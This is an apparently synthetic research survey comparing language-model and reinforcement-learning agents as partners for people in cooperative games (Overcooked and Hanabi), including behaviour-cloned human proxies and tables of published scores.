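# Language-model and reinforcement-learning agents as partners for people in cooperative games

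## The games, the agents and the two questions

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score, so the difficulty lies in coordinating. Researchers use these games to test artificial teammates. They pair a program with a person, or with a second program that imitates people, and record the pair's score. Most of this work uses the cooking game Overcooked or the card game Hanabi.

The programs are mainly of two kinds. A reinforcement-learning agent learns its behaviour by trial and error from the game's reward, often without ever playing with a person. A language-model agent uses a pretrained language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose its actions from a text description of the game. Human text often describes people helping each other, waiting for each other and getting in each other's way, so a language model may start its first game with usable expectations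 about how a partner will act. This report calls such expectations a human-like prior.

### Overcooked

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted a commercial video game into the version that most later studies use. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns 20 points for both cooks, so a score of 200 means ten soups. At every step each cook picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front. The cooks act at the same time, see the whole kitchen and cannot talk to each other. An episode usually lasts 400 steps.

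Five kitchens recur across studies. Cramped Room is a small shared space with one pot, where the cooks mostly have to keep out of each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate area, one handier for getting onions and the other for serving, and the pair does best when each cook does the job that is quicker from their side. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where cooks heading in opposite directions collide. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks. One can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots and the serving counter, so neither can deliver a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a longer loop where the fast but less obvious method is to pass onions across the central counter instead of carrying them around it.

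### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi as a test for AI because good play depends on working out why a partner made a move. Two to five players hold four or five cards each, and every player sees the others' cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5.

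On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight shared information tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Discarding a card restores one token. If a played card does not fit its stack, the team loses one of three lives. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25.

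Under Hanabi's published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but much research instead counts the cards played up to that point. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) call these strict and partial scoring in *The Convention Gap*. An average Hanabi score is hard to interpret without knowing which method the experimenters used.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: 8 from the opening supply, up to 17 regained by discarding and 4 from completed stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need, so strong teams rely on conventions, which are shared habits of acting or of reading signals that are useful only if the partner follows them too. For example, if two players have agreed to name a card's colour only when that card is playable, "green" also means "play it", but a partner who never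 made the agreement learns only that the card is green.

### Why a shared score still leaves a problem

Suppose two cooks have a soup ready. One should fetch a dish and serve it while the other brings onions for the next soup. But each has practised for a long time with another partner who always did the serving, so both fetch an onion, find the pot full, and wait for the other to serve. Both want the same outcome and each is following half of a good plan, but they score no more points for the rest of the episode.

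Carroll and colleagues saw something close to this in Asymmetric Advantages. An agent that had trained only with copies of itself used the top pot and ignored the bottom one. It waited for its human partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In a competitive game such a mismatch would do little harm, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. In their toy example, an agent expects the other player to play perfectly. It expects 3 points against an opponent but gets 7 when the opponent blunders, and it expects 8 with a partner but gets 1 when the partner blunders.

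Zero-shot coordination is the usual name for working with a new partner without practising together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a lever game to show how far this can differ from ordinary good play. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score 1 point if they pull the same one, which happens one time in ten by chance. Suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. It is the only lever that stands out, so two strangers who both choose it for that reason score 0.9, compared with an average of about 0.11 if they guess among the other nine. An agent that trains with copies of itself settles on one of the 1-point levers instead, so it scores perfectly with itself but gets nothing with an agent that settled on a different lever.

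An agent can also fail with an unfamiliar partner because it ends up in situations it didn't see in training, and this seems to explain much of the failure in Overcooked. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately, each with copies of itself, and then paired them with one another, a test called cross-play. They then repeated the training but started episodes from situations that had come up when different agents were paired. Different agents still never trained together, so they could not agree on a convention.

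| Kitchen | With own copies | With other agents | With own copies, varied starts | With other agents, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the three kitchens where strangers had done badly, most of the loss disappeared. The original agents had often failed simply because a new partner led them into situations they had never practised. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination itself. Carroll and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2019 but thought it unlikely, partly because agents trained with a varied population also failed with people. The later result is strong evidence against that judgment, though it concerns artificial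 partners from a single training recipe, and people may vary in ways that are harder to prepare for. So a good Overcooked score with a stranger is fair evidence that an agent copes with unfamiliar situations, but weaker evidence that it can anticipate what its partner will do.

### How reinforcement-learning agents train

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Its partner has the same habits, so training does not penalise odd ones.

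In population training, a group of agents learns together in changing pairs, instead of one agent learning with copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues periodically replaced the weakest agents with altered copies of the best. Training a group is meant to produce varied ways of playing, but because the agents share a score, they have a strong incentive to converge on one.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, designed Fictitious Co-Play to prevent that convergence. They trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved each one at the start, halfway and at the end of its training. They then froze the saved versions and trained a new agent to score well with all of them. The separate runs produced different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right, and the early versions stood in for unskilled partners. Players made tomato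 soup in episodes of 540 steps, and the researchers counted deliveries instead of points, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those of other studies.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method suited to games like Hanabi, in which players infer meaning from each other's moves. The agent learns the best move by assuming that a fixed policy, or rule for choosing moves, produced all past moves and that its own policy will produce all future ones. At level 1, the fixed policy is random. A random player's hint of "green" reveals only that the card is green, so no private code can form. Level 2 interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. Playing Hanabi without conventions, level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points out of 25 with copies of themselves.

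### How a language model plays

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs software that describes the game to it in text and turns its replies into game actions. ProAgent (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a typical example of this setup.

1. A program turns the state of the kitchen into sentences: who holds an onion, which pot is empty. The prompt also contains the rules, the list of permitted commands and, optionally, worked examples of sensible choices.
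2. The model writes a short analysis of the scene and a guess at what its partner intends, then names one macro-action. This is a high-level command such as "fill a dish with soup".
3. A checking routine tests whether the command is possible at that moment. If it is not, the model gets an explanation and tries again.
4. A hand-written controller finds a route and turns the command into single moves. Filling a dish may take three of them.

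Other systems give the model less direct control over play, mainly because it is slow. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPT-Agent, in which a hand-written state machine (a fixed set of situations, each with its own response) keeps the cook moving while the model writes code in the background to change the machine's rules. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes Co-π-tree, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a decision tree in Python and revises it over ten rounds of practice. The tree then plays without the model. In Hanabi the last step of the path hardly matters, since a turn is already a single choice and there is no route to plan.

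### What a test estimates

Write $J(\pi, h)$ for the average score that agent $\pi$ earns with partner $h$ over many games, and $H$ for the people whom the agent may meet. The quantity of interest is then

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim H}\,[\,J(\pi, h)\,],$$

the expected score of the agent averaged over those people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, set out the same objective, with every possible partner counting equally. A live trial, in which real people play with the agents, estimates it for the sort of people who signed up.

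Live trials are expensive and can't be repeated exactly, so many studies replace the human partner with a human proxy, commonly a program trained on recorded games to predict people's next action. Scores are then averaged over a different set of partners, $P$ instead of $H$, which changes the average and can change how the agents rank. Suppose half of all people go clockwise round Coordination Ring and half go the other way. Agent A always goes clockwise and scores 200 with the first half and 40 with the second, for an average of 120. Agent B goes whichever way its partner does and scores 140 with everyone. B is the better partner on average, but A would score 60 points more than B with a proxy that always goes clockwise.

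People also change as they play. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their human players worked out the self-play agents' stubborn habits and worked around them, which their proxy could not do. A fixed proxy may therefore underrate stubborn agents. Wang and colleagues compare the kinds of partner in use and judge that proxies of this type are neither varied enough nor close enough to the people an agent will meet. Strouse and colleagues treat artificial partners as a cheap way to choose which agents to test with people, which requires only that the agents be ranked roughly correctly.

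### What a language model might bring

If a language-model agent outscores a reinforcement-learning agent, the advantage could come from the model's information about the task, its predictions about people, or the hand-written routines around it. Only the predictions about people are a human-like prior, and the published systems combine all three.

In the ProAgent paper, Zhang and colleagues report a Cramped Room score of 204 when the model wrote both its analysis and its guess about the partner, 184 without the guess, and 100 when it had to name a command immediately. In that one kitchen, the guess added one soup and the written analysis about four. Even the gain from the guess need not come from knowledge of people. The first partner-prediction rules that GPT-4o wrote for Co-π-tree are nearly all of the type "a partner who holds an onion will put it in a pot", which anyone who knows the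 recipe could write. In Hanabi, knowledge of the task is even harder to separate from knowledge of people, because players have published guides to their conventions, and a model may have learned the rules and the habits from the same pages.

The routines may matter more than they seem to. Before building DPT-Agent, Zhang and colleagues had a range of language models each play a version of Counter Circuit alone and in real time, choosing macro-actions directly. All of them scored below the hand-written state machine running without a model, partly because they were slow and late orders lost points. The routines also produce some behavior that looks like tact. When ProAgent's model has no clear goal, its controller moves at random, which incidentally breaks up standoffs with a partner that won't give way.

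Comparisons between the two kinds of agent seldom hold the action interface constant. Zhang and colleagues used the same controller for every variant of Co-π-tree, but the reinforcement-learning agents they compared it with kept their own interfaces. Reinforcement-learning agents typically have to learn every step, while Co-π-tree chooses among six sensible jobs and a program handles the walking. To attribute a win to the human-like prior, one would want a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses among the same six jobs, or another way to separate out the routines' contribution.

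That leaves two questions. Does what a language model has learned from human text make it a better partner for people than an agent trained by reinforcement learning? When researchers use models that imitate people to rank agents, do real people rank those agents the same way?

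## Human proxies built from recorded play

Most human proxies begin with behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. Carroll and colleagues tested Overcooked agents with such proxies in 2019, and the method is still common. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked. They tested their own agents with behaviour-cloned proxies and with 73 people.

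### From recorded games to a clone

Carroll and colleagues built their proxies from games between people. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of them cooking for about 1,200 time steps per game. They threw out games that stopped early or scored below roughly what one person could earn alone, which they put at 220 points in Cramped Room and 150 in Coordination Ring. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, or about 36,000 decisions when both players' actions are counted. The clones therefore imitate reasonably competent and willing partners, because the filter removed most of the people who wandered about or gave up.

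The researchers next described each moment of play with 64 numerical features, which they chose by hand. The reinforcement-learning agents received a complete map of the kitchen, but a clone with so few examples would have struggled to learn from one. Most of the features give the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving counter, and a pot at each stage from empty to ready. The rest record where the player is standing, which way they are facing, and whether there is an empty counter beside them. None of the features describes earlier events in the game.

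A small neural network turns the 64 numbers into a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the person did, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to that action. If the model gave it a probability of 0.5, that decision contributes 0.69 to the sum, and if it gave 0.1, the decision contributes 2.30.

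This loss doesn't include the game's score, so a clone can predict people's actions fairly well and still score poorly. Most of the clones, when paired with copies of themselves, scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

An agent trained and tested with the same clone may score well only because it has learned that clone's quirks. Carroll and colleagues therefore divided the recorded games at random into two groups, each with about 18,000 decisions per kitchen, and trained a separate clone on each group. One clone was available as a training partner, and the other was kept for the test, where it stood in for a person. They trained five versions of each clone and picked one of each by hand, making sure that the test clone scored slightly higher than the training clone.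 They reasoned that the stand-in for a person should be the better player because a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies.

This separation protects against quirks of one clone but not against quirks that both share. The two clones are built from the same pool of players and use the same 64 features and the same kind of network. An agent that had learned to exploit a weakness of clones in general would still pass.

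### Why small errors compound

A clone learns from situations that people got into, but once it starts playing, its own actions help determine what comes next. If it turns left where a person would have put an onion in the pot, it may reach a situation that never came up in the recorded games. Its next prediction there is little better than a guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from the situations in its data.

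Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the clone picks the wrong action in a situation that the expert would normally reach, and let $J$ be the total cost over $T$ steps, with each step costing at most 1. Then

$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

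The bound contains $T^2$ because the clone can slip at any of $T$ steps, and a single slip can spoil every step that follows. In a 400-step episode with one slip per thousand decisions, the average loss would be 0.4 steps if each slip affected only its own step, but the bound allows a loss of up to 160 steps.

That quadratic growth is a worst case, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that it is often too pessimistic. If the clone trains with the cross-entropy loss and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert need only grow in proportion to $T$. If the expert's choices vary, the quadratic growth can return, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. But the paper's main results assume that the model could represent the expert exactly. People playing Overcooked vary, remember and learn,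 and no network that receives only 64 numbers about the present moment can represent that. The milder guarantee therefore doesn't cover these clones.

In practice, players can recover from most wrong steps in Overcooked. A more visible problem was that the clones got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. A model without memory is prone to this because its action probabilities stay the same when nothing in the kitchen changes. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three or more steps in the same position. They saw no other significant effect on its behaviour, but the rule means that the proxy gets out of a standoff because of its programmers, not because of anything it learned from people.

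A clone can also face situations that were not in its training data even if it makes no mistakes. It learned from people playing with people, but in a test its partner is a program that may do things no person in the recordings did. The proxy is therefore likely to be most realistic with agents that play like people and least realistic with agents that play strangely. When a strange agent gets a low score, the proxy may be partly responsible.

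A clone also cannot get used to a strange partner, as people do. In Cramped Room, the agents trained without human data always took the same path to the serving counter with a soup, even when a person was standing in the way. People worked this out and kept clear. A clone's choices depend only on the present situation, so it responds to that situation at step 390 exactly as it did at step 10.

To remedy compounding errors, Ross and colleagues propose letting the learner play, asking the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, adding the answers to the data, and training again. Carroll and colleagues suggest doing something similar for proxies, by regularly recording new games between people and the latest version of the agent. However, this requires people to come back after every round of training, and avoiding that is much of the reason for having a proxy.

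### The 2019 comparison

Carroll and colleagues compared six agents to find out whether those that had learned something about people would be better partners than those that had only learned to play with each other.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Uses human data? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Reinforcement learning with copies of itself | No |
| Population-trained | Reinforcement learning in a group of three | No |
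| Joint planner | Computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks and recomputes it after every step | No |
| Clone-trained | Reinforcement learning with the training clone as partner | Yes |
| Clone-aware planner | Plans around the training clone's predicted moves | Yes |
| Clone | Plays as the training clone itself | Yes |

In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to play well and relied on the clone to earn points. The researchers therefore began training with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copies with the clone. As an upper reference point, they also trained an agent with the same proxy used for testing.

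They paired the agents with the test proxy in 400-step games, averaged each reinforcement-learning agent's score over 100 games, and repeated its training five times. The scores appear in a bar chart without exact figures, but the ordering is clear. The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well with their own copies but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match even the plain clone. The clone-trained agent beat both. It still scored lower than the agent that had practised with the test proxy, so even the difference between two clones of the same pool of players lowered its score.

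The plain clone was surprisingly competitive here for a mediocre cook. Its advantage must have come from doing roughly what its partner was prepared for.

The planners were practical in only two kitchens, and their results were less encouraging for human models. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well, but one that relied on the other clone's predictions often did much worse. Both players chose their actions without randomness, so a slightly wrong model of the partner could trap them in a loop for the rest of the game. People rarely repeat themselves so exactly and might have broken the loop.

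For the live trial, the researchers recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one agent (self-play, population-trained or clone-trained), so each agent played with about 20 people. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than either other agent. It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two in the remaining kitchens. In some kitchens, a person paired with the clone-trained agent also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

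The pattern with real people matched the simulation, but Carroll and colleagues say it held "less strongly". They suspect this is because people adapted to the agents, which most helped the self-play agents, whose behavior was the most peculiar. The training clone was also probably a better model of the test clone than of a real person. It was a very poor model of people in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit kitchens, so they would expect the clone-trained agent to predict its partner's behavior incorrectly there.

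A change in training may also contribute to the difference between the simulated and live results. After the live trial, the researchers improved the training settings and reran the simulations, but they didn't repeat the trial. The two sets of results therefore come from slightly different agents, so the difference in effect size doesn't cleanly measure how much the proxy overstates the effect.

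The live result also depends somewhat on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games, some because the recording was broken and others because the person was mainly provoking the agent, for instance by getting in its way. When they included the uncooperative games, the clone-trained agent still beat the population-trained one, but its lead over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Leaving those games out is reasonable for measuring how well an agent helps someone who wants to cook. But some people will test a new agent to see what it does, and training with a clone built from filtered games won't prepare the agent for them.

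Gessler and colleagues later played with the agents that Carroll's team had released, including the clone-trained one, and found that they easily failed. When the researchers left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood still in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again, although they could perform every step needed to make another soup. This was informal play, not a measured experiment, but it suggests that training with a clone mostly prepares an agent for the things the clone does, and a clone built from fewer than ten games has a limited range of behavior.

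### Stronger proxies for Hanabi

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had plenty of data for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. All the games follow the H-Group conventions, a documented collection of signalling habits that players learn and combine. The players were strong, with an average score of about 23 out of 25.

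The researchers first trained clones with the same kind of loss as in Overcooked, but they gave the network a memory, so its prediction depends on everything the player has seen and done so far in the game. Memory is essential in Hanabi, where a hint may matter several turns after a partner gives it. During training, they also shuffled the colours at random, since the rules treat all five alike.

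Even with this much data, the clones were fragile. The challenge uses strict scoring, under which three wrong plays reduce the game's score to zero. The lowest scores in the archive are 1 for two players and 2 for three, so the clones had no zero-score games to learn from. The table shows how four clones performed when playing with copies of themselves, before and after a second stage of training.

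| Proxy | Zero-score games, clone | Zero-score games, after second stage | Average score, clone | Average score, after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player, first | 11.42% | 0.10% | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Two-player, second | 17.70% | 0.04% | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Three-player, first | 75.82% | 0.34% | 5.2 | 20.9 |
| Three-player, second | 66.02% | 0.20% | 7.3 | 21.2 |

Averaged over the two three-player proxies, the share of zero-score games fell from 70.92% to 0.27%.

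The second stage is reinforcement learning in self-play, starting from the clone. Ordinary self-play would soon replace the human conventions with private ones, so the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the clone. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{\text{BC}}(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau)\right).$$

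Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which rewards moves that lead to higher scores. $\pi^{\text{BC}}$ is the frozen clone, $\pi_\theta$ is the proxy in training, and $\tau$ is the game history as one player sees it. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the proxy's move probabilities differ from the clone's. It is zero when they are identical and large when the proxy almost rules out a move that the clone makes often. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between scoring well and staying close to the clone. The researchers used 0.2 and 0.3 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

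They trained several two-player agents that differed only in $\lambda$. With no penalty, the agent never scored zero in 5,000 games with its own copies, but it predicted only 33% of people's moves in games kept out of training, compared with 67% for the clone. It also played badly with the clone, which suggests that it had developed its own conventions. With a moderate penalty ($\lambda = 0.2$), the agent predicted 63% of moves, rarely scored zero, and completed more perfect games than any other version. At $\lambda = 0.7$, it predicted 67% of moves but scored zero in 113 games.

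Some evidence from real players suggests that this general approach keeps an agent compatible with people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) had earlier kept a Hanabi agent close to a clone in a similar way. With expert human partners, their agent outscored one trained by reinforcement learning to play with a clone. However, they tested it as a partner, not as a substitute for a person.

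Dizdarević and colleagues also restricted access to their test partners more than Carroll's team had. They keep the proxies and most of the archive private, release 3,079 games for training, and allow each registered entrant 1,000 test games over the internet in each setting. Nobody outside the team can therefore train an agent on the test proxies, whereas anyone with the full Overcooked recordings could train on Carroll's.

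### How human are the Hanabi proxies?

As one check on the finished proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues paired them with the original clones. These teams usually did well, but some failed completely. In one three-player comparison, a clone that averaged 7.19 with its own copies averaged 18.92 with two proxies. An agent trained without the penalty averaged 6.93 with the same two proxies. The proxies had evidently kept conventions that the clones could follow.

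The two-player proxies predicted the exact move 63% of the time in unseen human games, slightly less often than their clones. The three-player proxies did so about 44% of the time, compared with 51% for their clones. Exact agreement is a strict test when several moves may be sensible, and the person's move was among the two-player proxies' top two choices 82% of the time. But the three-player figures are low enough that a proxy may differ from a typical player in many decisions.

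Another check compared the proxies with the human archive on two broad measures, how much players knew about the cards they played and how often they gave a hint when they could. The proxies matched the archive almost exactly on both. This is fairly weak evidence, because two groups could give hints equally often and mean different things by them. The researchers also went through one game move by move and judged that the proxy had followed the conventions on 88% of its turns. They thought most of the lapses resembled mistakes a person might make.

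All of these checks rely on recorded games or on models made from them, so they mainly test positions that people regularly reach. The second stage of training changed the proxies most in rarer positions, where the clone used to lose the game. In those positions, the penalty keeps the proxy close to a clone that had little human play to learn from, and the rest of the proxy's behaviour comes from practice with copies of itself. The proxies now clearly survive these positions, but it is unknown whether they do so the way a person would.

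The same doubt applies to adaptation. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that their proxies are not static, since a network with memory can respond when a partner's moves don't fit the expected convention. But everyone in the archive used the same family of conventions, so the clones saw few examples of how a person deals with a partner who uses different ones, and the second stage supplied no human examples.

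The researchers call direct play with people the "ultimate validation" and leave it to future work. They propose having people play with the proxies and with other people, then comparing the scores and the players' experiences. This would show whether a proxy passes as a normal Hanabi partner. But a proxy used for testing also has to react like a person when its partner plays strangely. To check that, researchers would need to pair the same strange agents with proxies and with people.

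## Language-model and reinforcement-learning agents compared with artificial partners

Most direct comparisons of language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents use artificial partners. Some are models trained to imitate human players, but most are reinforcement-learning agents trained without data from human play. With these partners, language-model agents usually outscore reinforcement-learning agents in Overcooked, by several soups a game in some kitchens. Results are more mixed in Hanabi and in a multi-recipe version of Overcooked.

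### ProAgent against five learned agents

ProAgent was an early test of a language model as a teammate. Zhang and colleagues compared it with five reinforcement-learning agents in the five standard kitchens. Three were trained with self-play, population training and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), respectively. The fourth was trained with maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which rewards a population of agents for behaving differently from one another and then trains a new agent with all of them. The fifth was trained with cooperative open-ended learning (COLE), which concentrates training on the partners an agent currently works with worst. The researchers paired every agent with every other in both positions and ran five games per pairing.

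ProAgent had the highest average score in all five kitchens as the first player and in three as the second player. In the other two, it scored slightly less than FCP in Cramped Room (194 points to 196) and half as much as population training in Forced Coordination (31 to 62). Its largest leads were in Asymmetric Advantages, where it averaged about 229 in either position and no learned agent averaged more than 201, and in Counter Circuit, where it averaged 127 and COLE, the next best, averaged 98.

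Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents with five behaviour-cloned partners. ProAgent did best in four of the five kitchens and beat the best earlier method by more than 10% on average. Its score hardly depended on which position it played, whereas the learned agents did much worse on one side of the asymmetric kitchens. This is probably partly because ProAgent's controller can plan a route from anywhere, while a learned agent has to practise each side.

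The researchers' examples of good play depend little on understanding the partner. In one, ProAgent adds an onion to one pot while the other cooks, then fetches a dish in time for the finished soup, which is a sensible plan with almost any partner.

### How Co-π-tree turns reasoning into rules

To build a Co-π-tree, Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4o the rules of the game, a list of six permitted jobs and a few worked examples, and it writes two sets of if-then rules. The agent uses the first set to guess what its partner is doing from what the partner is holding and did last, and the second to choose its own job based on that guess. GPT-4o then translates both sets into a Python function.

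The function receives information about what each cook is holding, how full each pot is, whether any soup is ready, and which jobs the cooks did recently, but not about anyone's position. It outputs a job such as "pick up an onion", and a hand-written executor finds a suitable onion and walks the cook to it.

Next, the function plays practice games with one artificial partner. The executor logs each scene, whether the chosen job was possible, and whether the guess about the partner was right. The system keeps the new rules if they score at least as well as the best earlier version, and otherwise returns to that version. GPT-4o then reads the log of the best version, picks the branch that seems to waste the most time, and proposes a change to that branch only. When several attempts in a row bring no improvement, the system raises the model's temperature to make its output more varied.

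In one Cramped Room run with a clone as the practice partner, this process raised the score from 160 to 187. The original rules always predicted that an empty-handed partner would fetch an onion. The revised rules predicted that the partner would fetch a dish if soup was ready and no pot needed onions. Another revision stopped the agent from holding a dish while the soup was cooking.

### The main Overcooked results

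Zhang and colleagues tested the finished trees with artificial agents that hadn't been their practice partners. They repeated the process with each of six agents as the practice partner and averaged the results. The table gives average scores, rounded to whole points, with the agent as player 1 or player 2. CausalPlan, another language-model agent, adjusts the model's choices using learned estimates of cause and effect.

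| Kitchen and position | Self-play | Population | FCP | MEP | COLE | Clone | ProAgent | CausalPlan | Co-π-tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, 1 | 155 | 161 | 176 | 161 | 154 | 131 | 171 | 175 | 182 |
| Cramped Room, 2 | 158 | 159 | 170 | 169 | 154 | 130 | 168 | 170 | 180 |
| Coordination Ring, 1 | 104 | 119 | 136 | 152 | 150 | 96 | 151 | 156 | 166 |
| Coordination Ring, 2 | 128 | 128 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 96 | 143 | 152 | 162 |
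| Counter Circuit, 1 | 30 | 44 | 43 | 54 | 85 | 48 | 108 | 109 | 118 |
| Counter Circuit, 2 | 36 | 35 | 38 | 65 | 86 | 40 | 106 | 105 | 116 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, 1 | 151 | 148 | 141 | 116 | 188 | 150 | 257 | 250 | 275 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, 2 | 190 | 136 | 170 | 178 | 150 | 83 | 228 | 229 | 239 |
| Forced Coordination, 1 | 13 | 21 | 56 | 24 | 40 | 40 | 57 | 64 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination, 2 | 29 | 61 | 19 | 35 | 41 | 21 | 33 | 35 | 36 |

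All three language-model agents are well ahead of the learned agents in Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. In Cramped Room they are close to FCP, and even Co-π-tree's lead there is at most half a soup. Zhang and colleagues report that Co-π-tree improves on the average of all eight other agents, including the clone, by 35.4% overall. But its lead over COLE, the strongest reinforcement-learning agent overall, is about 29%, and roughly 70% of that lead comes from Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages.

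In Forced Coordination, Co-π-tree does much worse than the population-trained agent when it plays second. The researchers suspect that a tree picks up its practice partner's habits, such as when to leave an onion on the counter, and then does badly with a partner whose habits differ. Judging by their own figures, this probably isn't the main cause. The first version of the tree, which hadn't played any practice games, averaged 35.8 in that position, about the same as the finished tree's 35.6. ProAgent, which doesn't practise at all, averaged 33.3. The other four reinforcement-learning agents scored between 19 and 41, so perhaps the population-trained agent's success is what needs explaining.

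The pool consisted of the five learned agents and the clone, so only the clone was made from human data. Zhang and colleagues report only averages over the pool, so readers cannot tell which agent worked best with the clone. A gain of 60 points with the clone would raise ProAgent's average by only 10.

The partner pool also varies between agents, because a learned agent doesn't play with itself. Its average covers five partners, while ProAgent's covers all six. Replacing one partner may change the averages considerably. In the original ProAgent study, each learned agent had ProAgent among its five partners, and in the later study the clone replaced ProAgent. As the first player, all five learned agents scored 10 to 44 points lower in the later study in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. One would expect such a drop after replacing a good partner with a mediocre one, though other differences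 between the studies may have contributed.

Some of the learned agents may also be weaker than they need to be. Self-play averaged 151 and 190 in Asymmetric Advantages, where Co-π-tree has its largest lead. Yet the self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained scored 278 there with partners they had not trained with, slightly more than Co-π-tree's best average. Those partners came from the same training recipe, so they were probably easier to play with, but the result still shows that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that does very well in this kitchen with an unfamiliar partner.

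### Hanabi with human proxies

Hanabi allows a simpler comparison, since there is no route to plan. Dizdarević and colleagues paired their human proxies with DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. They gave R1 no special training in Hanabi. One version of the prompt described the current state of the game, and another also described the H-Group conventions, which the proxies follow.

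For comparison, they tested several agents trained on the games they had released and others trained without human data. The best-response agents in the table practised with a clone, like Carroll and colleagues' clone-trained agent. Other-Play trains agents not to rely on arbitrary choices between equivalent options, such as which colour to use as a signal. Each cell gives the average score, with the median in brackets.

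| Agent | Human games used in training | Test games | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 1,000 | 21.0 (22) | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 1,000 | 19.4 (20) | 11.9 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 1,000 | 14.0 (16) | 11.6 (6) |
| Other-Play | None | 1,000 | 13.9 (19) | 12.9 (18) |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | Released games | 1,000 | 12.8 (15) | 14.0 (16) |
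| Self-play | None | 1,000 | 10.2 (14) | 6.3 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None added | 100 | 9.9 (0) | 14.6 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None added | 100 | 5.4 (0) | 14.4 (18) |
| Clone | Released games | 1,000 | 2.1 (0) | 3.3 (0) |
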